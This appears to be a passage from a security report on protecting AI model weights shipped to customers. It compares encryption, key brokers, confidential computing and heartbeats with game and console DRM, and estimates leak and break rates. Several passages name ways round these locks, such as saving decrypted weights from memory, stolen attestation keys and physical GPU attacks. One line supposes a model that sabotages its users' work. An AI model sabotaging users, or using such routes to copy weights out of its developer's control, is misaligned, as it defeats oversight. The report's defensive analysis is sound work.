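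The product's strength therefore depends on when it decrypts the weights and where it keeps them. Irdeto's product page doesn't specify either, and it gives no test results. It also doesn't state whether a supplier can cancel a license before it expires. Irdeto's experience with Denuvo may at least help it hide the license check.

CryptoTensors, a research design, is much more open about how it works. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, extended Safetensors, a widely used file format for model weights. Each table of weights has its own encryption key, and a master key unlocks all of those keys. When a customer starts the model:

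1. The loading software checks the developer's digital signature on the file's header, which also contains the conditions of use.
2. It checks any conditions that apply to the computer, such as its identity.
3. It sends the header and information about the computer to a key broker, a server that controls access to the master key.
4. If the broker approves, it sends back the master key.
5. The software decrypts each table when the model first needs it and keeps the readable version in memory.

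A developer can also let the customer store the master key locally, but then it has no broker through which to withdraw permission.

The encryption slows loading. For a model with 32 billion weights, loading time rose from 41 to 95 seconds with one common software library, and from less than two seconds to 95 with another. In a detailed test, most of the extra time went into copying data rather than decrypting it. The file grew by only 178 kilobytes. These increases matter little to a company that starts a model once and runs it for weeks.

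But a model that runs for weeks is hard to withdraw. If the developer tells the broker to refuse further requests, the customer can keep using the model until they next have to load it, because the unencrypted weights stay in memory. A customer who saves those weights during a single authorized session no longer needs the broker to run the model.

Zhu and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. They assume an attacker who has the file but not the keys, such as a thief who copies it from a storage server, whereas an authorized customer has both. The developer could release the master key only to customers who prove they are using confidential hardware, which would combine CryptoTensors with protection like Google's.

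The table compares these locks with older ones.

| Lock | Closest earlier type | Where the weights become readable | How the supplier could withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model in a phone app | Encrypted program with a delivered key | Usually in the phone's ordinary memory | Through an app update or license check, if the app has one |
| Irdeto's AI product | Node-locked license with anti-tamper code | Not stated | Let the license expire |
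| CryptoTensors with a key broker | Activation that delivers a key | In ordinary memory, when the model first needs them | Refuse the key at the next loading |
| Gemini, connected | Periodic online check combined with console-style secure hardware | Inside confidential virtual machines | Stop the contact that keeps them running |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Not clear from Google's announcement | Not stated | Not stated |

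### Models that stay with the developer

A developer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need any of these locks to withdraw it. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw models that it ran itself. Customers didn't have the weights, so Anthropic could end access by refusing their requests.

Customers who lose access to a hosted model keep only the answers they have already received, although they can use those to train a weaker imitation. By contrast, the 2025 restrictions on chip-design software left installed copies running in China. If Anthropic had delivered its weights to customers, it would have needed a working lock on each copy to comply fully.

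Customers have less control when the developer hosts the model. Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, told Google that running Gemini on its own premises let it analyze factory data without the delays of a remote service and keep strict control of that data. Developers can easily withdraw a hosted model, but customers with similar needs may refuse to use one.

### Evidence of breaks

Research on phones and other small devices does not show whether anyone has publicly broken a locked frontier model on a customer's premises. Huang and colleagues survey only phones, and Zhou and colleagues exclude graphics processors with confidential computing, the type in the server Google specifies. Their attacks therefore don't count as breaks of Google's lock.

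A lack of reported breaks would also be weak evidence that the lock is strong. Google's product is new, and it is expensive to study because each deployment needs an approved server and a visit from a technician. A company or government that extracted Gemini's weights would have good reason not to disclose it.

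## A forecast for AI weights shipped to customers

Locks on AI models in customers' data centers are too new to have much of a track record, so a forecast has to start from older, similar systems. The forecast depends heavily on the comparison, because Denuvo sometimes failed within hours, while the Xbox One's boot hardware held for more than 12 years.

### The closest past systems

The table matches three ways of shipping a model with the systems they most resemble. A heartbeat here means regular contact with the developer that the model needs to keep running.

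| Way of shipping | Closest past systems | How long those held |
|---|---|---|
| Software lock on ordinary computers | Denuvo, Cubase's dongle, encrypted models in phone apps | Denuvo: hours to about five years. Cubase SX 3: at most about seven months. Phone apps: simple methods recovered models from 18 of 29 |
| Confidential computing with a heartbeat | Game consoles (for the hardware), DirecTV's smart cards (for the constant contact) | Nintendo Switch: about 10 months. PlayStation 3: 3 years 2 months. Xbox One: over 12 years. DirecTV: hackers broke three generations of cards in about eight years |
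| Air-gapped appliance | A console that never goes online, a license server on an isolated network | The same hardware times, but the vendor could withdraw nothing before a license expired |

The longest times in the table partly reflect weak demand for an Xbox One crack and a shortage of people cracking Denuvo. The shorter times are a better guide to how long protection would last on a model that someone badly wants to keep.

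Requiring a regular heartbeat gives the vendor more control than console makers had, since a banned console still ran its owner's games. DirecTV is a closer comparison because its pirates needed the signal. But someone who has extracted the weights can run them without the heartbeat, just as someone who has recorded a film can watch it without the broadcast.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer removes a small set of a model's most important weights and delivers them separately as a key. Without the key, one locked image classifier scored 1.02 percent on a test with 100 categories, about the same as guessing. A thief who copied the locked file from storage would therefore get almost nothing. A licensed customer, however, needs the key to run the model, so against that customer the scheme is only as secure as the hardware that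 holds the key, and the paper does not cover attacks on that hardware.

### Why weights may be safer than games

Anyone with $70 could buy a Denuvo game and study it at home, whereas a frontier model might be shipped to 50 organizations. The developer would know all of them by name and could sue most of them. A hobbyist who cracks games for the challenge can't easily get a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Keeping such hobbyists out is a real advantage, because one or two of them largely determined how well Denuvo held up for several years.

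The size of the files helps less than it seems to. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a research organization, says that size favors the defender because large files are easier to monitor and harder to smuggle out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits per weight, which would shrink a model of that size to 1.5 terabytes. One of RAND's example safeguards limits a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour, and copying the file out at that rate would take about 430 years.

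But a developer can enforce that limit only on a network it controls. A customer with the readable weights could copy all 1.5 terabytes to one portable drive.

### Why weights may be more exposed

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. For €22 million, far less than the developer spent, an attacker could hire 100 experts for 220 days at €1,000 a day each. Nobody is known to have spent anything close to €22 million on cracking a game.

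Governments can also spread the cost of hacking tools over many targets, so RAND warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break from scratch. It estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 serious hacking operations a year.

AI is making protected software easier for everyone to analyze. Agents can already reverse-engineer small protected programs in minutes, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a freely downloadable model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

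Confidential computing suits a customer who rents a cloud server and doesn't want the cloud company to read its data. The cloud company controls physical access to its servers and has little to gain from attacking them. When a developer ships weights, the most important difference is that the customer controls physical access to the machine and may be the one trying to break the protection.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from a server's protected memory. Both require physical access to the machine, so a server in the attacker's own building is much more vulnerable than one in a guarded cloud data center. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip designers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the protection fast. Console makers made the opposite choice because they expected owners to attack their own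 consoles, so comparing today's AI servers to the Xbox One makes the servers look more secure than they are.

It is less clear how exposed the graphics processors are. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, but that its successor, the B100, does. Google's first Gemini servers for customers use the H200, from the same generation as the H100, while its newer ones use Blackwell, the B100's generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights on Blackwell as protected in memory and on every link between processors. But *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access can recover readable weights from a graphics processor even with confidential computing switched on. Blackwell should be safer than the H200, but showing how much safer would take a public test by people with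 the machine and good laboratory equipment.

Extracted weights also lose nothing without the developer's services, whereas a cracked game may lack updates and online play.

Because of these differences, an ordinary company is less likely than the gaming public to break a lock, and a determined government is more likely to. A single forecast for all customers would therefore be misleading.

### The chance of a public leak

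For the weights to become public, only one customer has to leak them. Suppose each of N customers leaks them at an average rate of h per year, independently of the others. The combined rate is then Nh, and the chance that nobody has leaked the weights by year t is

P(no leak) = e^(−Nht)

With 50 customers and h = 0.02, Nh is 1, so the group averages one leak a year even though each customer has only a 2 percent chance of leaking in that time. The chance of no leak in the first year is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent.

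Nobody has measured h, although RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two. An h of 0.02 is at least plausible. If 50 people at each customer have access to the weights and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking them in a year, h is about 0.025, not counting outside intruders.

Intruders could add substantially to the risk that weights leak. RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Many customers probably protect their servers less well than the AI companies do.

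The table shows the chance of no leak for other values.

| Customers and period | h = 0.005 | h = 0.02 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 customers, 1 year | 94% | 79% | 55% |
| 12 customers, 3 years | 84% | 49% | 17% |
| 50 customers, 1 year | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| 50 customers, 3 years | 47% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A developer that wanted a 90 percent chance of no leak over three years with 50 customers would need h to be about 0.0007. At that rate, the average customer would leak about once every 1,400 years.

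The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but all the customers may have the same hardware. One flaw could expose them all, as the hypervisor bypass did for Denuvo games. If such flaws lead to a public leak at a rate of g per year, however many customers there are, the exponent becomes −(Nh + g)t. With five customers, h = 0.02 and g = 0.3, the chance of no leak in a year is 67 percent, compared with 90 percent without shared flaws. Even with a single, perfectly honest customer, the chance could not exceed 74 percent.

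Uncertainty about h has the opposite effect. Suppose a new lock is equally likely to be good, with h = 0.002, or bad, with h = 0.038. The average is still 0.02, but the chance of no leak among 50 customers in the first year rises from 37 to 53 percent, because a good lock would very probably survive. Over three years, it rises from 5 to 37 percent. A first year without a leak would raise the chance that the lock is good from 50 to 86 percent.

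The calculation covers only leaks that become public, not copies that a government or company keeps secret.

### Stopping one unwilling customer

When a developer wants to stop one customer, the number of other customers hardly matters. If this customer would succeed in breaking the lock at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the lock is still intact t years after the customer starts trying is e^(−rt).

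A customer's motive to resist largely determines r. A company that is happy with its contract may never attack the lock, so r is close to zero. If the same company learns that it will lose a model its factories depend on, r could rise sharply. Years without an attack are therefore weak evidence of what a customer will do when the developer tries to withdraw the model.

The table gives rough failure rates for the lock with two kinds of customer, and the chance that it still works after two years. The rates are judgments based on the older systems, the physical attacks and the customers' likely motives.

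| Way of shipping | Ordinary company under contract | State or rich organization determined to keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| Software lock | r = 0.05, 90% | r = 1.5, 5% |
| Confidential computing with a heartbeat | r = 0.01, 98% | r = 0.35, 50% |
| Air-gapped appliance | r = 0.03, 94% | r = 0.7, 25% |

Against the determined customer, a software lock lasts about eight months on average at a rate of 1.5. That is close to the upper limit for Cubase SX 3 and longer than the several months one researcher needed to analyze Denuvo in Hogwarts Legacy. The heartbeat system, at a rate of 0.35, lasts about three years on average, roughly as long as the PlayStation 3 and much less than the Xbox One. If its true rate were a third of that, the 50 percent would become 79 percent, and if it were triple, 12 percent. The figures for ordinary companies depend more on honesty and fear of lawsuits than on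 the lock.

A heartbeat has another advantage if the developer keeps the decryption key. The developer can withhold the key until the server proves which software it is running. Once the developer refuses to send it, the encrypted file on the customer's drives is useless, so the customer has to extract the weights before the model stops. The customer has less time to do that if the developer gives no warning.

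This protection depends on the server's proof being genuine. *πCreds* (2026) points out that researchers have extracted the keys servers use for these proofs, and that this completely undermines the proofs. The makers of these processors do not promise to resist such physical attacks. A customer with such a key could make an unprotected server look like an approved one, and the developer would send it the model's decryption key. The heartbeat might then continue normally long after the customer had copied the weights.

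An air-gapped appliance has to keep its decryption key on site, at least until the license expires. The customer can keep attacking the appliance after relations with the developer break down, and the developer won't receive any sign of tampering. The table therefore gives the appliance twice the heartbeat system's rate for a determined customer.

### How long a leak matters

Copy protection on a game provides most of its benefit in the first few weeks, when the publisher earns most of the game's revenue. If a model has a dangerous capability, the lock on its weights matters until people can freely get an equivalent capability elsewhere.

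*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that delay on December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model with public weights, and the best closed model available to the public had reached its score 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with public weights, the gap was 177 days. Earlier releases were about two to six months behind when they came out.

If the three-month estimate is right, the lock has to protect a new model for about that long. With 50 customers and h = 0.02, the chance of a leak in that time is about 22 percent. A later leak would add little to what the public could already download.

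Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. With a four-month gap, the chance of a leak early enough to matter rises to 28 percent. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. At ten months, the chance of such a leak is 57 percent. The private tests may be the better guide, because a model can't have seen their questions in training. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026, but it could grow again.

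Raschka's figure measures only past gaps. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, while Kimi had 337. Nobody knows yet how long a model with public weights will take to reach 368. Raschka also compares only models that the public can use, and acknowledges that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer shipped a model to selected customers before releasing it more widely, the real gap could be longer.

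Two models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in one skill. A model with public weights might match a closed one at programming and mathematics but be far worse at answering questions about making a pathogen. For a developer worried about pathogens, the relevant delay is the time until public models catch up on that skill.

In some cases three months is irrelevant. If a developer withdraws a model after discovering that it sabotages its users' work, a safe substitute helps only the customers who switch to it. If a court or an export rule requires the developer to stop a customer from using a model, a similar free model may not remove that obligation. A model trained on a company's own secrets may never have a public equivalent.

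Stolen weights can also stay useful after the model is out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A rival developer could apply those methods to its next model.

### Arguments for and against relying on locks

Gekker and colleagues argue for confidential computing. The more than 20 leaders and experts they consulted, from AI companies, governments and other organizations, ranked it fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. One advantage is that a developer can run a model on hardware it does not own, including customers' servers, and keep control of the weights. Customers whose data cannot leave their premises could then use closed models. Two years earlier, experts interviewed by RAND had overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was important,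 although RAND judged that versions for graphics processors were not ready yet.

The same two publications also give the main arguments against relying on it. Gekker and colleagues write that today's protected processors were not built for sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. RAND requires protection against physical attack at SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by leading state groups, and found that graphics processors lacked it. RAND also says that at SL4 third parties should never have access to the weights or to the protected system that holds them. That is hard to reconcile with delivering the system to a customer, even though RAND lists customers' premises among the places where models need protection.

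*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the strictest protection, which would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each in a single facility, and limit how much data can leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that weights are easier to protect than research ideas because a company can keep them on a few central servers. A developer gives up that advantage when it ships copies to customers.

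*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen are already supported by commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second person checked only seven of the 20 for readiness and agreed exactly on five, so most of the ratings are one researcher's judgment. The conclusion about states is still convincing, because a state that runs the model also has the hardware.

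Better hardware could change this. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the entire model inside. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, so attackers would have far less to target than on an ordinary server. The participants ranked it eighth in importance. RAND had recommended similar devices in 2024, when it considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

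Such a module could also enforce a license by requiring a newly signed permit every week and erasing the weights if none arrived. Petrie's proposal for AI chips that need a license to operate would restrict the chips instead of the model. A customer with stolen weights would then also need chips that run without a license. That could help once most powerful chips had such a mechanism, but older chips would still run the weights.

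The two sides mostly have different customers in mind, so they disagree less than they appear to. Confidential computing is a good reason to ship a model to a bank that the developer could sue. If the customer is a government that might become hostile, and the developer could not accept it keeping the model forever, confidential computing is not a good enough reason to ship it. The developer should host the model itself, even though it may lose the sale.

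### Evidence that would change the forecast

An independent physical test would be especially informative. If skilled attackers had one of Google's Blackwell servers for a year and could not extract the weights, the 0.35 estimate for a determined customer would look too high. If they succeeded in a month with cheap equipment, the estimate would be far too low, and it would be hard to justify shipping weights to anyone with a strong motive to extract them.

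Developers could also publish how many customers hold restricted weights and how many leaks they know of. If h were 0.01, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 customer-years would be only 5 percent, so a record of that length without a leak would suggest that h is lower. Fifty customers would take six years to build up such a record, but several developers could do it much sooner by combining their figures. Per-customer watermarks like those of Liu and colleagues would make the count more reliable.

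A developer could test revocation by getting a real customer's agreement, stopping that customer's model at an unannounced time, and publishing the result. A success would show that the mechanism works on a cooperative customer, but would be little evidence that it works on a hostile one. A failure would be alarming because the mechanism would have failed even with the customer's cooperation.

Commercial pressure could raise the risk without any new attack. Customers will dislike a model that stops after 30 minutes without contact with the developer, and a large customer may persuade the developer to allow 30 days. Refusing contact could then take up to 30 days to stop the model, and the customer would have longer to attack it while it ran. AI agents that could defeat large commercial protections on their own would raise the rate of successful attacks on software locks first, because physical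 attacks on servers still need someone at the machine.
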